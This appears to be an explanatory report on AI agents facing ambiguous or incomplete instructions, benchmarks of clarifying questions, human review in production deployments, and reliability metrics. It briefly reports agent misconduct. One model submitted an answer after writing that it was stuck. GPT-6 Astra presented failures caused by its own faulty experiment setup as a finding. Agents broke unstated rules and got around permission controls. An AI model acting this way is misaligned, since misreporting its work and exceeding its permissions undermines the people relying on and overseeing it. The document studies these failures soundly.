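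If a traveller tells the main agent to switch to the 13th, a helper may keep searching for flights on the 12th. In many systems, the main agent can't change a helper's instructions until the helper has finished. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) let helpers pause at any point, explain a problem and request a new goal, more context or different tools, then continue with their earlier work intact. Across three benchmarks, one of which drew on Gaia2, this raised the success rate by an average of 9.1% relative to the best rival system, equivalent to a rise from 50% of tasks to about 55%.

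The benchmarks included many obstacles besides changed goals, so the gain doesn't measure how well the method handles a change of mind. The helper also pauses only when it notices a problem. If it is successfully finding flights on the 12th when the user switches to another date, it has no reason to ask for new instructions, so the main agent needs a way to interrupt it.

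## Ambiguous and incomplete instructions

A traveller who changes the date midway at least sends a message about it. When the first request is unclear, the agent has to notice the problem unprompted. Suppose a traveller writes on Monday 8 March: "Book me a cheap flight from London to Lisbon next Friday." That sentence has three kinds of gap:

- Two readings: "next Friday" could be the 12th or the 19th.
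- A missing detail: London has several airports, and the traveller hasn't named one.
- An unstated limit: "cheap" implies a maximum price, but the traveller hasn't given it.

Of the three problems, a missing detail is the easiest to notice because it is the only one that may leave a field empty in a search form.

Unclear requests are common. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 1,000 real chatbot conversations. It found difficult user behaviour in 22.6% of them, most often missing information. The conversations covered many subjects, so the rate for travel bookings may differ. In the researchers' own test of tool use, removing essential details from the requests cut GPT-5.4's success rate from 44.0% to 24.8%. Contradictory demands, changes of goal and hostility all did less damage.

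### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask when

p × L > q

where p is the chance that its best guess is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong guess and q is the cost of the question. That last cost includes the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and some loss of trust if it asks too often. Suppose a question costs the traveller £1 in time and trouble (all the sums here are invented):

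| Action | Chance the guess is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a seat from Heathrow without paying | 40% | £0.50 | £0.20 | Guess |
| Buy a non-refundable £180 ticket for the 12th | 10% | £180 | £18 | Ask |

The agent should ask about the date, even though it is much surer of the date than of the airport. To buy that ticket without asking, it would need to be more than 99.4% sure of the date, because £1 is 0.56% of £180.

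The rule assumes that the agent can't find the answer itself, for instance in the traveller's profile, and that the traveller's reply will settle the matter. It also needs a reasonable estimate of p, which some models lack. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested whether a model asks for clarification when it is unclear what a speaker is referring to. Before training on the task, the model did worse than random guessing, asking a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failing to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones.

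### What a missing detail costs

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, measured the effect of missing information by removing it from tasks that agents could already do. The tasks came from three existing tests: MCP-Atlas for tool use, SWE-Bench Pro for code repair and TheAgentCompany for office work. A language model divided each request into pieces of information, rated how much each piece mattered and how easily an agent could guess it, and then deleted one or two. A deleted piece could concern the goal, a constraint, an input such as a file, or the context. The paper gives the example of a request to book "a reasonable flight" without a budget, which is a missing constraint.

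Trial runs sorted the results into requests on which agents always failed, requests with varying outcomes and requests on which agents reliably inferred the missing piece. The final set has 285 requests of all three kinds. Agents tried each one three times, with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the original request. The table shows the share of MCP-Atlas tasks that each model solved at least once in three tries:

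| Model | Full request | Detail missing | Detail missing, questions allowed | Questions per extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | about 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | about 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | about 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | about 7 |

The table omits Gemini 3 Pro because the paper gives two different gains for it. Asking questions recovered between 43% and 67% of the loss. GPT-5.2 asked in more than 90% of runs but gained no more than Sonnet 4.5, which asked far fewer questions.

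The size of the loss is partly a result of the study's design. Pu and colleagues chose half of the MCP-Atlas requests because agents had always failed on them in the trial runs, so the table doesn't show how large the loss from a typical omission is. It is better evidence of how much of the loss agents recover by asking and how the models differ.

The benefit of asking questions also depended on the type of task. In code repair, where agents can often infer a missing detail from the surrounding code, Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the incomplete tasks and gained nothing from the question tool, which it seldom used. GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91% with the tool. On the office tasks, which were hard even with full instructions, asking added only 4 to 7 points.

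Pu and colleagues also varied how they described the user to Sonnet 4.5. With no description, it asked 186 questions in 300 runs, and its average partial-credit score rose by 23.3 points. When they described the user as very busy, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. When they described the user as present and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points, which is 80 more questions than with no description but only 2.3 more points.

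### Gaps that appear during the work

Some gaps become visible only after the agent has started. A request for a "quick" connection may look clear until the search returns layovers of 50 minutes and two hours. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, tests agents on such gaps with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each task contains three to five "blockers", pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that the agent can't work out for itself. The share of blockers that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about fell from 61% to 11% when it had only the task description and couldn't explore the database.

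The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague, which gives the answer if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The test scores the questions as follows:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 penalises both needless questions and missed ones. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

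The next table shows the share of tasks solved at least once in three tries, with all the information and with the option to ask for it:

| Model | Database, full information | Database, may ask | Software, full information | Software, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
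| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so the "may ask" columns show nearly all of the recovery. The models failed in different ways. On database tasks, GPT-5.4 resolved only 23% of the blockers, although over half of its questions were relevant. Gemini resolved 59% but asked many irrelevant questions. Opus 4.6 resolved the most (61%) and had the highest Ask-F1 (57.5%), but it sometimes wrote that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

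Trinh and colleagues attribute the collapse to poor judgement about when to ask. The grading makes the collapse larger, because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. If Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in about 14% of runs. It would succeed at least once in three runs about 36% of the time, close to its actual score of 39.3%. A model that handles most gaps correctly can therefore score poorly. Such strict grading is often fair for bookings, since a ticket with the right date but the wrong airport may be useless.

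Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%, compared with 38.3% for Opus 4.6. These scores are not comparable with those in the paper, where Opus 4.6's two scores average roughly 24%. Some of the improvement may come from training on similar tasks, because 200 of the benchmark's 300 tasks are public.

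### Answers that come too late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, examined when an answer is most useful. They expected its value to fall as the agent does more work that depends on the missing information:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(0) is the value of having the answer at the start, and C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that depended on the missing information. If an agent based six of its first ten actions on the wrong airport, the answer is then worth at most 40% of its original value. The formula treats those six actions as irreversible, which is true of a ticket purchase but not of a search.

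The researchers, at PricewaterhouseCoopers, took 84 of the LHAW requests and turned off the question tool. They supplied the missing information themselves at set points, measured against the length of a run with full instructions. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced more than 6,000 runs. These are the shares of tasks solved at least once in three tries:

| When the information arrived | Tool use, goal missing | Tool use, input missing | Code repair, goal missing | Code repair, input missing |
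|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the request | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, information about the goal lost most of its value between the 10% and 30% points, while information about an input lost value more gradually. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point is the first or second action. The practical advice is to settle the goal before starting work. The samples are small, though, and the drop from 78% to 50% is a difference of five out of 18 combinations of task and model.

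Gulati and colleagues state in their abstract that an answer in the second half of a run leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The code-repair results contradict this, since even the latest answers were better than none. This is probably because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can reverse a series of tool calls. The office tasks showed no reliable effect from the timing of answers about goals, partly because agents rarely solved the tasks under any conditions.

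In 300 further runs on office tasks, agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs, on average 43% of the way through, and Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that no model asks about goals at the best time. But the evidence that early answers help came mainly from the other two tests, so it is uncertain how much asking late hurt performance in these runs. GPT-5.2 also succeeded less often than Sonnet 4.5 (3% against 11%), despite asking more often and earlier.

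For the Lisbon trip, the agent should settle the date before it searches, because every result depends on the date. It can wait to ask about the maximum price until it has seen the fares. If the cheapest fare is £60, it may not need to ask.

### Unclear goals and unstated rules

An agent that isn't told the goal often stalls, but one that isn't told a rule usually finishes the job and breaks the rule. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *AM-Bench* by grading task completion and rule-following separately. They rewrote 48 computer tasks so that the goal, the context or the rules were either ambiguous or missing. They then ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in four scaffolds each, for 20,160 runs in total.

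Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how well the agents would have done with answers, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average result under full instructions.

| Instructions | Finished the work | Kept the rules | Did both | Did both, if questions were answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
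| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates are optimistic because they assume complete answers and ignore any rule the agent broke before asking. Even with these assumptions, asking would have recovered only part of the loss, and almost none of it when the rules were missing. For example, an agent that hasn't been told a traveller's price limit has no obvious reason to stop before paying.

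When nobody answered, a missing goal did more harm than an ambiguous one, but by the estimates the ambiguous goal was more harmful. Agents presumably notice missing information more easily than a second meaning. Pu and colleagues likewise found that vague wording such as "the file" could be harder for agents than a complete omission, because it often led them to confidently assume the wrong thing. A request that says "next Friday" may therefore be more dangerous than one with no date.

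GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best with complete instructions, but with incomplete ones they averaged 17.0% and 13.6%, behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 24.8%. How often agents asked questions depended more on the scaffold than on the model. Agents in the NullClaw scaffold asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three scaffolds. NullClaw was 2.3 points behind the Codex scaffold in actual success but 6.4 points ahead in the estimates. A buyer who compared the two without answering their questions would choose Codex, which would be the wrong choice for a service where customers reply.

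### Why agents guess

The scaffold's defaults are the best-supported cause of guessing, because researchers have changed them and seen the agents' behaviour change. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding agents and found that some scaffolds strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had started writing code. They then added instructions about when and how to ask, and a second question tool. The share of tasks solved rose from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7.

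Codex improved most when the instructions said it must ask or fail, while Claude Code improved more when they forbade it to infer answers from the existing code. The defaults therefore explain much of the guessing in Codex but less in Claude Code. Developers also can't assume an instruction that works in one agent will work in another.

Training that rewards finished tasks may also teach models to guess, but the evidence is indirect. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews an earlier study in which models tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. That study attributed the behavior to the way models learn to predict the next word, but didn't test this explanation. Other experiments show that training can reduce guessing and teach models when to ask, though they don't show that earlier training caused the guessing. The HiL-Bench researchers trained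 the open model Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of blockers found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses larger penalties of 2.0 for answering too early and 0.8 for an untargeted question.

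Tests may also encourage guessing. Many give an agent the same credit for a lucky guess as for asking a question that resolves the ambiguity, and when nobody is there to answer, asking can only lower the score. None of these studies shows that this scoring has influenced how companies train their models. The rise in HiL-Bench scores since April 2026 may reflect companies improving what a test rewards, or a general improvement in the models.

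### One right answer and a user who always replies

An agent's response to an unclear request is hard to grade because the request can have more than one reasonable reading. If the answer key contains a flight on the 12th, an agent that reads "next Friday" as the 19th fails, although many travellers would mean the 19th. τ-bench's auditors treated such tasks as faulty, but a test of ambiguity needs them, so its designers have to decide which alternative readings to accept.

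Pu and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by removing requests that had turned into different but valid tasks. If a request for users aged 18 to 34 loses its age range, an agent that lists all users has completed the new request correctly. When every trial run failed in the same way, a language model checked whether the agents had completed the shortened request. This check removed 18 of 233 candidates from the office tasks. It could still miss requests with two or more valid readings, because agents could follow different readings in different runs.

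AM-Bench applies the original rules even when the agent never receives them, which explains its 0% score for missing rules. In one scheduling task, the complete request forbids the agent to open certain protected files. The version with missing rules replaces that ban with an instruction to use any validation material that seems useful. An agent that opens the files fails. The score correctly reflects that the agent broke the unstated rule, but it is weak evidence of poor judgement because the instructions practically encouraged the agent to open the files.

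Yang and colleagues, by contrast, test agents with user messages written in advance, so an agent that asks a question gets no real reply. They describe agents that stop to ask for clarification as over-cautious and count those runs as failures. Some of the drop from 44.0% to 24.8% may therefore come from agents that asked sensible questions.

Simulated users who always reply also distort results, because they make asking questions seem to have no drawbacks. In LHAW and HiL-Bench, the user is always available and knows the answer to every relevant question. A real user may be away, as Fowler was when Operator bought the eggs, or may not know the answer. The training method in *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewards a model for asking questions that a user could realistically answer and whose answers aren't already in the request. For example, a traveller can say which airport is convenient but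 probably not which fare class to book.

A simple remedy is to subtract a cost for each question from the value of the extra tasks solved. In LHAW's tool-use tasks, asking questions let GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 each solve 32 more tasks, so the two look equally good at asking if questions are free. But GPT-5.2 asked about 480 questions, while Sonnet 4.5 asked 186. At illustrative prices of £10 for an extra task and £1 for a question, Sonnet 4.5's questions produced a net gain of £134 and GPT-5.2's produced a net loss of about £160. A company would have to choose its own prices. Ask-F1 also penalises needless questions, but it applies the same penalty whether the agent asks a waiting colleague or calls someone at midnight.

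### Asking first or confirming before payment

An agent can also fill the gaps with sensible defaults and ask for confirmation once, before it commits to an action. For the Lisbon trip, it might assume the 12th and the traveller's usual airport, find a flight and write: "Heathrow to Lisbon, Friday 12 March, 07:20, £142, non-refundable. Shall I book it?"

Showing the traveller a specific flight suits booking because searches are easy to repeat. It also replaces several questions with one about a real option. The full date lets the traveller confirm which of the two readings is right, and the named airport shows what the agent assumed about the missing detail. Showing the price helps especially when the traveller hasn't stated a limit, because travellers may not know their limit until they see a fare.

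Asking first is most useful when the early work takes a long time. If an agent spends two hours preparing the wrong report, a confirmation at the end comes too late to save much of that time. A confirmation can also leave out important information. If the agent searched only for flights from Heathrow, the traveller won't learn that one from Gatwick costs £50 less unless the agent adds the best alternative to the message. Some travellers will also approve a wrong date without noticing it.

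The ask-or-act rule can take that last risk into account. If m is the chance that the traveller overlooks the mistake in the confirmation, and a repeated search costs almost nothing, the agent should ask a separate question first when

p × m × L > q

With the £180 ticket, a question that costs £1 and a 10% chance that the traveller overlooks a mistake in the confirmation, the agent should ask a separate question if its guess has more than a 5.6% chance of being wrong. Without a confirmation, the threshold was 0.56%. The agent should still ask about the date, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, because the expected loss from relying on the confirmation is £1.80, more than the £1 cost of asking. If there is a 2% chance that the traveller wants the ticket for someone else, the expected loss is 36p, so including the passenger's name in the confirmation is enough.

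None of these studies compared asking questions early with using defaults and a confirmation, so the choice rests on this kind of reasoning. The closest support comes from Huang and colleagues, who recommend that scaffolds let agents ask about an unresolved point before any tool call that depends on it. For payments, a scaffold can go further and require confirmation. Ordinary code can fill in the message from the actual order and block the payment until the traveller agrees. If the date, flight, passenger or price changes after that, the code should cancel the approval and ask again.

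## How organisations run agents in production

Most organisations that run agents let them take only a few steps before a person checks the work, as when the traveller is asked to approve a payment. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 306 valid survey responses, 86 concerned a system in production or in a pilot with real users. Of the teams interviewed, 14 ran a system in production and six ran one in a pilot.

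Every survey question was optional, so the main percentages rest on far fewer than 86 answers:

| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 surveyed systems |
| Agent takes fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 surveyed systems |
| Team uses a model as supplied, without further training | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Agent follows a workflow fixed in advance | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
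| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 surveyed systems |
| Team has no set of test tasks with known answers | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| "Core technical performance" is the biggest challenge | 38% | 29 surveyed systems |

Even with a random sample, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Most of these agents probably worked in short stretches, but the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

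In a fixed workflow, developers set the order of the tasks and the model carries out each one. One insurance company's AI agent always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Teams avoided training models further mainly because it takes effort and may have to be repeated when the model is replaced. Switching models causes problems even without further training. Some teams kept an old model running alongside its successor because the new one broke workflows built around the old one's behaviour.

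Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the top challenge. Their survey supports this only loosely, because the category that 11 of 29 respondents ranked first also covers speed, scale and computing resources. In the interviews, which are better evidence, teams described tests that covered too few cases, errors that became more common as tasks grew more complex, and older company systems whose security rules restricted what an agent could do.

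### How limits narrow the gap

These practices narrow the gap between demonstration and production mostly by making the agent's task easier. Fewer things can go wrong in a short, fixed workflow, and restricted permissions limit the damage when something does. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in running software and proposes repairs for an engineer to carry out.

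Three teams let agents make changes only in a copy of the live system. At one of them, software tests the changed code before merging it. Another team built a layer of simplified tools between the agent and its production systems. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but reported that agents could get around these controls when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

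Choosing employees as users also helps. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. Interviewed teams often started with employees because mistakes do less harm inside the company and a colleague could step in. Many of these users are also experts in the task. A nurse who reviews an insurance request knows what a correct one looks like, whereas a traveller may not notice that a fare excludes baggage.

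An agent's good record with expert employees is therefore weak evidence that it could serve the public. The survey contains little evidence about travel, because only one respondent named it as an application of a deployed agent.

### What a reviewer can miss

Human review removes only the errors that the reviewer notices. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each of 30 steps, and a reviewer notices and fixes 80% of errors (both figures are invented). Without review, about 26% of runs contain an error. With a review after every ten steps, nearly 6% still do. A single review at the end gives about 5%, so on these assumptions the extra reviews don't reduce the number of errors that get through. They are useful mainly because a person can stop the agent before it pays for something or builds more work on a mistake.

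Early reviews may also catch errors that are hard to see later. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that matched a client to a nearly identical record belonging to someone else. It then fetched the wrong profile and applied the risk rules to it correctly. Every step passed its own checks, and the team took several days to discover the problem. Pandey, an independent researcher, doesn't name the system or give a failure rate, so this is an anecdote. But a booking agent could easily do the same with two travellers who share a name. A reviewer who checked only that the card and loyalty number matched the selected profile would approve the booking. The reviewer would have to compare the profile with the original request to catch the error.

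Relying on people also leaves many teams without a measured success rate. The 15 teams without a set of test tasks used customer feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the agent. Feedback can be slow, and the insurance team learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

Two teams reduced the reviewers' workload by having a language model score its confidence in each answer. Experts reviewed the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, nobody would check the high-confidence answers, some of which may be wrong.

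### The cost in speed and autonomy

Most deployed agents do not need to respond quickly. Of 53 surveyed systems, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. Interviewed teams said an agent that took five minutes was still more than ten times faster than handing the task to a colleague.

Waiting for approval can take much longer than the agent's own work. An agent might finish in five minutes and then wait two hours for a reviewer to reply. That delay may be acceptable for insurance paperwork, but a flight offer will probably have expired by then unless the airline allows a hold. Approval is even harder to fit into a telephone call, and the two interviewed teams that built voice agents were already struggling to match the pace of conversation.

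A fixed workflow also copes badly with anything its developers didn't foresee. Nick Ung of the ride-hailing company Lyft makes this objection in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026), a newsletter survey of agents in use. Lyft has people handle sensitive matters such as fraud and safety, but it doesn't prescribe every step an agent must take.

Lorica concludes that companies should limit an agent's authority without needlessly restricting how it reasons. This seems to suit travel better than a fixed sequence of steps, because a traveller can change the date at any point, and a compulsory confirmation before payment works whatever order the agent searches in. Lyft's account doesn't compare the two designs' failure rates, so the case for this approach is based on argument rather than data.

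### Projects that never reached production

Pan and colleagues also found longer runs when they included prototypes and research systems, more of which took tens of steps or had no set limit. They interpret this as developers tightening control as agents move towards production. But they didn't follow individual projects over time, so projects that needed long runs may instead have failed to reach production.

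Failed projects are mostly missing from the survey. The researchers recruited respondents at an agent summit, a meetup on agents in production and an online course, and through professional networks. They asked anyone who had worked on several systems to choose the most familiar or the most developed one. Of the 111 respondents who stated how far their system had progressed, 82% said it was in production or a pilot. That percentage reflects who answered the survey, so it cannot be used to estimate the chance that an agent project succeeds.

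The same selection means the survey cannot show whether short runs and human review helped projects survive. Abandoned projects may have used them just as often. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

According to Lorica, the energy research company Wood Mackenzie reported nearly the opposite, that 88% of its AI proofs of concept never reached widespread deployment. This is one company's count and covers AI projects in general. A proof of concept is a cheap trial that a company may expect to drop, and a tool that one department uses every day might not count as widespread. The figure also comes from an Amazon Web Services blog post about the shared platform on which Wood Mackenzie now builds agents, so both companies had a reason to stress how badly the old approach worked.

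Consultancies' widely quoted failure percentages need the same scrutiny. If a company starts 100 projects, and 20 enter service in the first year and another 30 in the second, the failure rate is 80% after one year and 50% after two. Readers can't tell from a percentage how many agent projects reach production unless they also know the date, the definition of failure and the sample. A forecast of cancellations doesn't show how many projects have been cancelled.

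### Longer runs in 2026

Models have improved greatly since the interviews, but there is little direct evidence on whether organisations now let deployed agents work alone for longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are quickly getting better at speeding up AI research. That work concerns ability, and companies decide separately how far to let an agent go without asking.

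Running time is also a poor measure of autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Running time alone would make the better model look less autonomous. A more useful measure would be how much of a job an agent completes between human checks.

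OpenAI says its agents Codex and ChatGPT Work normally run with automatic review and a policy on when to ask for confirmation. Automatic review might let the agents work longer between human decisions, but the test scores don't measure how long they do so in practice.

The companies in Lorica's survey mostly keep people in charge of the final decision:

- At Duke Energy, an American utility, agents coordinate the engineering simulations used to plan the electricity grid. Engineers review the results and decide what to do.
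- DBS, a bank based in Singapore, uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and its staff are responsible for the final analysis.
- Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment, connected an agent to live equipment data so that technicians can ask questions about faults. In an internal benchmark, a 20-minute diagnosis took about 20 seconds.

A chain of 70 agents probably takes more than ten steps, so DBS may allow longer runs than most of the 2025 systems did. It is unclear from the description whether anyone checks the work during a run. Lorica warns that most such results come from vendors or the companies themselves, which have little reason to publicise agents they withdrew.

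Some of the work that makes an agent usable happens before anyone builds it. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years consolidating customer records and replacing fragmented systems before it launched an agent for supporters. An airline with conflicting booking and payment records would face a similar task, because a better model can't identify the correct record without further evidence.

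### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested what agents can do without the human help that most deployments provide. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, from October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks based on the organisation's own work, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt at each task.

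The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that a person who submitted any of the results would have had them rejected or sent back for revision. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on those two newer models and four others. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led its index of general capability.

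An agent that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because the requirements it misses may be the hardest. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. The agent then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer could not have fixed the main conclusion by correcting the wording alone, because part of the experiment had to be repeated.

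The test also becomes harder as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. It is less surprising that no model passed when the remaining tasks are ones that models still fail. The results come from a small set of tasks at one research organisation, so they can't be used to predict how well an agent would rebook a flight.

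An organisation can benefit from agents that fail its standard for independent work. In an invented example, a report takes an employee four hours to write, and checking and repairing an agent's draft takes two, so the draft saves half the time. But it saves no time if the employee finds a hidden error and has to start again. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work, while its staff still do the tasks that need more judgement.

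## Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, whether it can tell that it has failed, or how much damage its failures do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure these properties separately from accuracy, their term for pass@1.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One test was GAIA, whose 165 questions require web searches, file reading and calculation. The other was the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after an audit found faults in the rest. Each test used one scaffold, and the researchers varied the conditions:

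- They ran each task five times without changes.
- They had GPT-4o reword each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
- They injected tool faults at a rate of 0.2.
- They changed the tools' formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the log for broken rules. The study groups the results under four headings borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they chose the metrics before the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress couldn't influence the choice.

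### Consistency

If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, then

outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

| Success rate on the task | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | (1.0 − 1)² = 0 |
| 80% | (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| 100% | (2.0 − 1)² = 1 |

A task that the agent always fails also scores 1. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task therefore scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1.

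The preprint's formula gave zero to any task whose runs didn't all agree, so four successes in five scored the same as a coin toss. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, four readers pointed out the error and the final version corrects it. Consistency scores quoted from the preprint are too low. The corrected score is slightly too high when there are few runs. For example, an agent with a true 50% chance of success can't split five runs evenly, so its expected score is 0.2 instead of 0.

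Consistency also covers which actions an agent takes, in what order, and how much time, money and computing it uses. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. For a flight booking, the order matters much less than the outcome. A traveller doesn't care whether the agent checked the baggage rules before or after the seat map, although an auditor might.

### Robustness

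Fault robustness compares an agent with itself:

fault robustness = accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, with a maximum of 1

The scores for rewording and changed formats work the same way. The ratio separates robustness from ability, but a weak agent can still score well. An agent whose success rate drops from 20% to 19% scores 0.95, while one that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.90, although the second still completes nearly four times as many tasks.

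Most models scored close to 1 under injected faults, and 14 of the 15 on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA scored at least 0.95. The researchers conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully, but few of the faults, which were injected at a rate of 0.2, reached the agent. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021, or about 2%, of calls. At that rate, the agent would see no fault in about four in five runs with ten tool calls. Nine tenths of the injected faults were also of kinds that normally produce an error message, such as timeouts and rate limits. The high scores are therefore good evidence only about rare, visible errors. Tests with permanent or silent faults found much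 larger losses.

Rewording did more harm, with scores on GAIA ranging from 0.66 to 1.00. Most of the leading models lost little on the airline tasks, perhaps because the airline's tools leave fewer ways to act on a misreading than an open web search does. Some of the variation may come from the rewordings themselves, since the researchers describe filtering out only formatting debris and very short texts. In one of their examples, a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower becomes a question about Paris, which removes a step from the agent's reasoning. A rewording that lost a detail would instead make the agent look fragile.

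### Predictability

A travel company might let an agent buy tickets alone when it is at least 90% confident and send other bookings to a person. Whether that works depends on two properties of the agent's stated confidence:

- Calibration is the match between confidence and results. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the bookings to which it gives 80% confidence are correct.
- Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5.

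An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which bookings to check. The study's predictability score, based on a standard measure called the Brier score, combines the two:

predictability = 1 − the average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

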